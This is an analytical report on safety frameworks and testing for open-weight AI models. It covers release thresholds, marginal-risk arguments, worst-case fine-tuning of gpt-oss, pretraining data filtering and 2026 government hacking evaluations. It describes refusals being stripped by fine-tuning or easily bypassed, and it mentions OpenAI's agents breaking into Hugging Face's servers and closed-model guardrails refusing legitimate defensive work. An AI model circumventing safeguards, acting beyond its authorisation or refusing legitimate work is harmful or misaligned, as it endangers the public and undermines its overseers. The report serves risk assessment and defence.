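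The other federal arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

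The accord's reported terms concern how a company governs itself, so they should cover a signatory's open models as well as its closed ones. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have all published weights. But the accord doesn't bind the Chinese companies that make many of the largest open models, and its reported terms don't require a model to pass any test before release.

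## How developers' safety frameworks decide on open weights

California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide how dangerous a model must be before they withhold it. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind follow roughly the same procedure. They name a harm, set a capability threshold (the level of ability at which a model could help cause that harm), test the model against it, add safeguards if the model exceeds it, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because most safeguards run on the developer's servers and don't come with the download.

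### From a named harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A harm qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost without advanced AI, using only existing tools such as those of 2021.

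OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches High in hacking if it removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

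Before releasing a model rated High in biology or hacking, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Tests can't show everything a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and EU law, treats the results of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. OpenAI has also treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. This caution matters more for open weights, since outsiders can keep improving the same model for years with better tools and training methods.

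The published thresholds may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Hosted and built-in safeguards

Hosted safeguards run on the developer's servers and include filters that block dangerous requests or answers, abuse monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Built-in safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, are part of the model itself. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the built-in safeguards and can try to remove them.

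Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists six examples of safeguards against misuse: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, finding and patching jailbreaks, verifying users, and paying people who report flaws. Only safety training goes into the weights. People can still report flaws in an open model, but a fix helps only if users download the new version, which a malicious user wouldn't do.

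Refusal training alone is a weak barrier. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of open models with every safeguard deliberately removed. Hundreds are based on gpt-oss, the open-weight release that OpenAI delayed in July 2025 for more safety tests.

Some harms are particularly hard to address when the developer does not host the model. OpenAI thinks monitoring use after release may be a better way to deal with harmful manipulation, such as election interference, than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but the developer of an open model cannot monitor how people use it, so it would need a convincing test before release. OpenAI describes its own approach to this risk as exploratory.

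*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, treats biological and hacking misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before larger-scale misuse occurs, and the company can then withdraw the model. This reasoning doesn't apply to open weights, which a developer can't withdraw after release.

OpenAI's security rules create a further difficulty for publishing the weights of a model it rates High. The rules require controls against theft of the weights, because a thief could use the model without the hosted safeguards. Publishing the weights would let anyone do the same.

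### What the current frameworks say about weights

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, covers open release in the most detail. It requires Meta to test safeguards against the attacks that each type of release makes possible. Attackers can send clever prompts to a hosted model, but with an open model they can also continue the training. Meta must therefore train an open model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of what users could get from it.

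In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release." The new rule is "Deploy with mitigations", which lets Meta release the model if tested safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta also lowered the bar for calling a model high-risk. The main standard used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it is enough that the model could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should count as high-risk. The new release rule may make little practical difference for open weights, since Meta would still have to find a safeguard that withstands retraining.

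Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk approves a release. The company must also publish a safety report for each new frontier model, open or closed, and update the report if it later opens a closed model. This addresses a complaint by Özcan and colleagues (2025) that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing any assessment against its own framework. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would be a good test of the new rules. Before the first Muse models came out, sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that open versions didn't add new levels of risk.

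Google DeepMind's framework also allows open release. Before a model that has reached a misuse threshold can be released externally, the company must judge that safeguards have reduced the risk of harm to an acceptable level. It must also either protect the weights adequately or judge that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This exception removes only the duty to protect the weights, so Google DeepMind would still have to judge the risk of misuse acceptable even though nearly all the usual safeguards would be missing.

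Google DeepMind's framework leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not name. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the update's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. The same criticism applies to OpenAI and Meta, whose own executives also make the final decisions. It is more serious for open weights than for hosted models, because a better-informed committee can't later reverse the release.

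| | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | April 2025, under revision | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Who decides | Leadership, after advice from an internal group | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | An unnamed governance function |
| Rule above the threshold | Strong safeguards before release | Safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | Safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
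| Rule for open weights | Safeguards must suit the way it distributes the model | Safeguards must withstand further training | May waive protection of the weights if benefits outweigh risks |
| If a rival has released a comparable model | May adjust its requirements | Tests comparable models and reports the results | May count the added risk as low |

Other developers, including Microsoft, Mistral and Z.ai (then Zhipu), committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for severe risks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, takes account of how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had only a policy for moderating inputs, with no further testing of dangerous abilities. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it would need a fuller framework for any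 systemic-risk model.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that a model must not cross. It also assesses the environment where a model will be used, which open release changes considerably. The national *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee revised in September 2025, gives guidance to the whole industry and is less like a company's release procedure.

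It is harder to tell how far safety frameworks influence the companies that publish China's largest models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable safety evaluations. The companies may have tested their models privately, but outsiders could not check.

### Marginal risk as a decision rule

The usual argument for publishing a powerful model is that people can already get something equally dangerous elsewhere. On this view, developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and tools. If anyone can download a model that is just as good at hacking, withholding another one protects hardly anybody and denies it to researchers, small companies and people who need to keep their data private.

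OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. After fine-tuning the model for malicious tasks, it concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, whether open or closed. Özcan and colleagues object that this comparison relies on "a moving target". Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any developer having to justify the total.

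Small permitted increases in risk could add up quickly. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by no more than 2 percentage points over what public models already allow. If the chance starts at 10 per cent, ten releases could each pass this test and together raise it to 30 per cent. If developers instead measured every model against the original 10 per cent and allowed a total increase of 10 points, the sixth of these releases would fail.

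OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each use a fixed baseline for at least some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares the biological help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI, and Meta compares hacking scenarios with what attackers could do without frontier AI. Under these thresholds, new releases therefore don't make it harder for a model to count as dangerous.

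But a fixed baseline can also lead to odd results. If five open models could already help a novice make a weapon, a sixth would still be over the threshold even if it added nothing. This is the best reply to the moving-target objection, because one company's restraint won't undo the effects of earlier releases. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a fixed baseline to classify the model, then consider rivals' models when they decide on safeguards. That is a sensible compromise, although the baseline can still move at the stage that affects the release.

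*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If both models were open-weight, OpenAI's safeguards could hardly be more protective unless they were built into the model and harder to remove.

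Meta's change of wording from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" also makes it harder for a rival's release to take a Meta model out of the high-risk category. A model can't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model also enables it, but it can substantially contribute to one even if the attacker had alternatives. Meta still tests comparable models and publishes the results, and these could influence its decision.

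The marginal-risk argument also depends on choosing the right comparison. A closed model with the same abilities is a poor match for an open one, because its developer can block dangerous requests and ban users. Google DeepMind considers the other model's safeguards as well as its abilities, which is better than comparing test scores alone. The comparison should also account for size. If Model A could hack as well as an open model the size of Model C, publishing Model A would still add risk, because far more people have the hardware to run it.

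The least careful developer can also set the baseline for everyone else. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The second company can then cite that release to justify its own. Publishing second is also easier, so several cautious companies could wait for a careless one and then follow within weeks.

Low marginal risk is a good reason to publish a model when a similar one is already open, equally easy to run and no better protected. It works badly as the only rule for a long series of releases, because small increases in risk can add up. A developer could reduce this problem by also reporting the total increase from a fixed baseline.

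### Models at High and Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level. While it could not yet rule out Critical, OpenAI had already added encryption and other protection for its weights, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools.

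To publish the weights of a model it rates High under its present framework, OpenAI would need built-in safeguards that survived retraining, or a rival's release that justified adjusting the framework's requirements. Publishing a model rated Critical would be harder still, because OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of protection, of which only alignment of the model itself would be released with the weights. The other three are sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

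OpenAI's labels don't bind other companies, but the abilities behind them would probably cross other companies' thresholds. Meta, for example, would rate a model high-risk if it wrote a working exploit for a critical flaw in widely used software. OpenAI says Astra can develop exploits for unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Under its own framework, Meta could not publish the weights of a model that strong without a safeguard that survived further training.

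A developer with no framework could publish an open model at this level, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would then have grounds to reconsider their own requirements. The first such model would therefore have effects beyond what its own users do with it.

Supporters of open release can reply that models good at finding flaws also help people fix them. Meta has committed to studying how much a dangerous ability helps attackers and defenders, and to considering early access for groups such as major software providers and open-source projects. Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the model, so the argument about defence supports delayed publication more strongly than immediate publication.

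### Model B just under and just over a threshold

Suppose Model B's developer has adopted Meta's framework. At 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, Model B is well below the 10^26 FLOP that would automatically bring it under the framework. The framework still covers Model B if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than the developer's existing models, and this example assumes that it is likely to be more capable at hacking.

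The developer first tests the model on simple challenges, in which it must break into a single, lightly defended target or solve a self-contained puzzle. For an open release, the developer must fine-tune the model for the task before testing it. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge and passes the safety check only if it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the challenges in every category.

That is a stricter limit than it sounds. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

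**1 − (1 − p)^10**

This reaches 75 per cent when *p* is only about 13 per cent. Ten attempts is realistic for open weights, since a user can retry a downloaded model many times without anyone noticing.

Suppose Model B solves 14 of 20 challenges (70 per cent) in its best category. It counts as "moderate or lower" for attacks on networks and for finding software flaws. The developer still has to assess fraud, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. If those assessments find no further problems, the responsible executive can approve the release, and the company publishes its safety report with the weights.

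If Model B solves 16 challenges, or 80 per cent, it is provisionally rated high-risk, and the developer can't release it without running harder tests. These include breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms, and exploiting a serious flaw in popular software. If Model B doesn't reach the high-risk level in these tests, its rating returns to "moderate or lower" and the developer can publish it.

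If Model B succeeds at either task, the developer needs safeguards that bring the risk back down even if people retrain the model. Training it to refuse hacking requests would probably not be enough. The developer could keep Model B on its own servers with filters and monitoring, or give it to vetted security teams first. It could still publish a weaker model that can do neither task.

The scores of 70 and 80 per cent differ by only two of the category's 20 challenges, and luck alone could easily move the result that much in either direction. The developer should therefore treat 14 out of 20 as inconclusive and either run the harder tests anyway or add more simple challenges. The few weeks of extra testing are worthwhile because the developer can't take back a release.

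If the developer fine-tuned a comparable open model in the same way and it also solved 16 challenges, Google DeepMind's rules would let the developer count this in favour of release. Under Meta's rules, Model B would still be provisionally high-risk and have to go through the harder tests.

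## Testing the worst case and building in safeguards

Model B's hacking score in the previous section came from a copy that its developer had trained further for hacking, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. Developers of open models have often tested less thoroughly. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers note that other recent open releases came with refusal rates for unsafe requests, which describe only the model as shipped.

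A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has it and withholds it. This matters because people can remove the safeguards from published weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss, as released, scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused them all. A copy that OpenAI had trained further scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

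### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested it with worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains its own model further to estimate the most harm that others could do with the weights. The researchers assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about as many parameters as Model A. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, which is probably better than what most adversaries would have.

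The tests covered biology and hacking. The researchers left out speeding up AI research, the third ability that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold for it and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. They made one copy of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, trained another on specialist biology questions with a web browser available, and trained a third on 264 practice hacking challenges. OpenAI has not released any of these copies.

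For comparison, the team tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a determined user could get out of a hosted service.

The biology copy beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It did not match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had created training data for that skill. OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks. The altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 on these tests and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Further training generally made gpt-oss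 the strongest open model in biology. Before that training, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the tests.

Further training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, which require a model to chain many steps together, every model failed unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but an intruder on a live system would risk being detected long before finishing them.

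According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after this training. That finding contributed to the decision to publish. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same further training, so their comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

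### What the gpt-oss result leaves open

Wallace and colleagues thank SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for their feedback. The main text doesn't describe their criticisms, but it lists the study's weaknesses. There was little training data, and it had gaps, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from pretraining might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. The tools were basic, and some scores had margins of error of several points.

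Most of these weaknesses would make the model look safer than it is, so "did not reach High" means that OpenAI did not get the model to that level with this much effort. The researchers also accept a version of the moving-target objection from the previous section and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The hacking result is a particularly poor guide to stronger models. Most of the gains in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing hardly helped. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Newer models have fewer of these general weaknesses. The security company Irregular tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, and its report *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a model that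 keeps track of a long attack and recovers from failed approaches. Hacking-specific training could well add more to a model like that than it added to gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A team at the research organisation RAND has since tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the team's leader, Steph Guerra, says that the models' abilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing the safeguards was cheap. She adds that information is only one small step towards an attack, since the attacker would still have to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. Testers can't safely carry out the whole process, so they test single stages. A high score on biology questions is good evidence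 that a model could help with some of those stages, but much weaker evidence that a novice could complete them all with its help.

### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training changes how a model responds, but most of what it learned in pretraining remains. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a team from the research group EleutherAI, Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed.

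The filter first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms and passes any with fewer than two, which was over 90 per cent of the collection. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to discard. This second stage took about 0.8 per cent as much computing as training the main model, and the whole filter ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list caught, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. This removed plenty of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

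The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each trained on 550 billion tokens, which comes to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula from the first section, about a five-hundredth of Model B's figure. On questions about dual-use biology, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they weren't shown a list of possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted for 10,000 steps, more than ten times longer than safeguards added after pretraining, which usually fail within a few hundred. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those later safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for ordinary users too, since a hospital or bank that adapts a model to its own documents doesn't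 want to weaken its protections by accident.

Ten thousand steps is still not much. O'Brien and colleagues' own attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and they acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be getting good training data. The public research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would take rarer expertise. That should deter an amateur, but a government weapons programme could easily afford the data.

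Filtering failed when the researchers gave the models the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well if they first read a relevant scientific abstract. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped, but no combination withstood both further training and access to the texts. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is only partly reassuring, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers to novices.

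The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which had no clear benefit over filtering alone. Other teams have filtered out toxic language, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. If they are right, filtering should suit biology much better than hacking, which draws on the same programming skills developers want their models to have.

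Partial cuts to training data seem to achieve little, even in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but with its refusals removed, the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount.

Built-in refusals to help with hacking also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026).

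Guerra doubts that safeguards will ever be fully tamper-resistant, and says they can't be in closed models either. RAND therefore recommends obstacles along the whole path to a biological attack, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for early signs of misuse, and being able to trace an attack to its source. These would work whichever model the attacker used, but an individual developer can't provide most of them.

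### What government institutes found in 2026

Two government institutes, AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested large Chinese open models in the summer of 2026. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

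CAISI (2026) published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. The institutes therefore tested a hosted version, and its set-up limited them to a selection of hacking tests. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

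Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. Less than a year earlier, gpt-oss without hints had failed in every simulated network OpenAI tried. The improvement was clearly large, though the results don't measure it exactly because the networks were different.

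Kimi K3 did less well at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, it scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, with credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Irregular's own test of long attacks gave less reassuring results. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, the first closed models succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now succeeded too.

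Built-in safeguards did little to stop the testers. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits and network attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit. Its refusals seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The biology test scored answers for willingness and detail, but not for accuracy.

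In July, AISI also published its own hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that both open models trailed the closed ones by some months. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals easily. A full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Lower prices let attackers make many more attempts.

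Neither institute reported worst-case fine-tuning of these models. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without its built-in safeguards, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The institutes' scores are therefore closer to what an ordinary user gets on the day of release than to the worst case that OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss.

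### How a test can mislead

Most of these faults make a model look safer than it is, but an unrealistic target can make it look more dangerous.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Too little effort | The score rises when someone adds better tools, instructions or training |
| Refusals counted as inability | The score is near zero and the records contain refusals, not wrong answers |
| Too few attempts | The success rate changes a lot when testers repeat the test |
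| Old baselines | A stronger open model has come out since the comparison |
| Leaked or guessable questions | The score falls on unpublished questions, or the model can pick the right answer without seeing the question |
| Text-only tests of a multimodal model | The model accepts images, but none of the tests contains one |
| An unrealistic target | The simulated network has no defenders and raises no alarms |

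Small changes in testing effort can affect a model's score, and the tools around the model can matter even more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. On 23 November, the Israeli company A Security published a test in which each model powered the firm's own team of four hacking agents against newly built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws in every run and GLM 5.3 averaged 86 per cent, matching or beating five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test suggests that good tools, which attackers can also build, can make up for much of a model's weakness, but a vendor's test of its own system is not strong evidence that open models have caught up.

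Ten attempts are too few to rule out a rare success. If Kimi K3 completes the company network one time in ten on average, it would fail all ten runs about 35 per cent of the time, and the institutes could easily have reported that it never finished.

Baselines go out of date within weeks. SecureBio's comparison of gpt-oss with other models left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out in 2025 after SecureBio had finished its analysis. A month after GLM-5.2 was released, Kimi K3 overtook it as the strongest open model at hacking.

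A model can score well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the dual-use biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Published tests also often leak into training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. In October 2026, Scale AI and CAISI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry. Scale says it keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it.

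Text-only tests are a growing problem as open models learn to read images. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models that handled only text, using text-only questions. A model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may give help that a written test doesn't measure.

### A test plan for Model B

Model B's developer has to start filtering before pretraining, because filtering can't remove what the model has already learned. It could first train two small models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to check that the filter works on its own collection. That would take about 0.4 per cent of Model B's pretraining compute. Filtering the full collection would take even less, because the compute needed depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. At the rate O'Brien and colleagues report, checking 40 trillion tokens would take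 about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1 per cent of Model B's pretraining compute. A text filter would miss diagrams and scanned pages, so images need a separate check.

After training, the developer makes the same kinds of altered copies as OpenAI did: one without refusals, one trained further in biology and one trained further in hacking. A budget of $1 million would buy 500,000 H100 hours at an assumed $2 an hour, enough to run 750 chips for four weeks. At 35 per cent of peak speed, that is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 per cent of the compute used to pretrain Model B. The testers should give every copy a web browser, because searching can supply knowledge that the filter removed. They should include questions with images and repeat the hardest tasks many times. If the true success rate were 5 per cent, sixty attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A run with GLM-5.2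 cost $46, so at that price sixty attempts at a simulated network would cost less than $3,000.

| Stage | What the developer does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Tries the filter on two small models, then filters the full collection | 0.5% of pretraining compute |
| After training | Makes and tests the three altered copies | 5% of pretraining compute |
| At least a month before release | Gives outside testers the shipped model and the altered copies | Staff time and fees |
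| Final week | Compares the results with the newest open models | A few days |

Outside testers need time and access to more than the finished product. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes 18 days of work on a closed OpenAI model, from first access on 26 October to the final report on 13 November. SecureBio tested the model with all its safeguards, with the hosted biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards at all. With the hosted filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The hosted filters had blocked these requests throughout, so customers of the closed service would have been unlikely to notice the flaw, but an open release would have included it in the weights.

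Model B's developer can keep all the copies on its own servers and let testers connect to them, so that no dangerous version leaves the company. The developer should write down in advance which results would stop the release, because a team that has spent months on a model will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

The comparison with other open models has to come last. As of early December 2026, it should include at least Kimi K3 and GLM-5.4, and the developer should give the stronger of them the same further training as Model B. Without that step, which OpenAI skipped with gpt-oss, the developer can't tell how much of the danger comes from Model B and how much from the further training.

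## Adding images, audio, video and more languages

Model B's test plan included questions with pictures because the model takes in images. A developer that adds sound, video or another language has to extend the plan again, and some additions bring in laws that apply regardless of a model's size. The risks and the laws depend largely on whether the model takes in the new kind of material or produces it. A model that reads photographs can help someone fix a failed experiment, while one that generates them can produce a fake nude of a classmate, which an EU ban has covered since 2 December 2026.

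### How a model takes in pictures and video

Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta published in August 2026, combines an image encoder with a language model. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the encoder cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, processes them together and merges each block of four into one token. A final step converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words, so that model can process a picture and a question together.

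Each image token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels. Muse Glimmer allows at most 4,096 tokens per image, or about 3.2 million pixels. Many phone cameras take pictures of 12 million pixels or more, so the software has to shrink them, and small print may become unreadable.

The model treats video as a series of still pictures. The software is set to sample two frames a second, up to a maximum of 96, spread evenly over the clip. In clips longer than 48 seconds the frames are further apart, with gaps of about 38 seconds in an hour-long video. The model doesn't process the soundtrack.

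The encoder has about 1.8 billion parameters, roughly 6 per cent of the total. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page for the compressed versions, offers the encoder as a separate 1.4-gigabyte file. Without that file, the model handles only text.

Models that take in speech use a similar encoder for short slices of sound. To produce sound or pictures, a model needs another component that turns its output into a recording or an image. Muse Glimmer has neither ability.

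### Photographs from the laboratory

A novice who can't describe what went wrong in an experiment can photograph it and ask an AI model for help. Safety frameworks cover such help, but text-only tests don't measure it. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains practical questions about virus experiments and includes images. Expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Meta reports VCT scores for Muse Glimmer and three other open models, along with scores on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures.

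| | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Meta rates Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". It argues that the model is unlikely to enable new threats because others of its size do about as well and larger open models do better. The comparison with Gemma and Qwen supports this argument, since anyone who can run Muse Glimmer can run those models too. Kimi K3 is a weaker comparison because it has at least 2 trillion parameters and needs a powerful server. A compressed Muse Glimmer runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and comes within two points of Kimi K3 on ProtocolQA. Meta also does not state in its model card whether the VCT runs included the pictures or whether it gave a copy of the model extra biology training beforehand.

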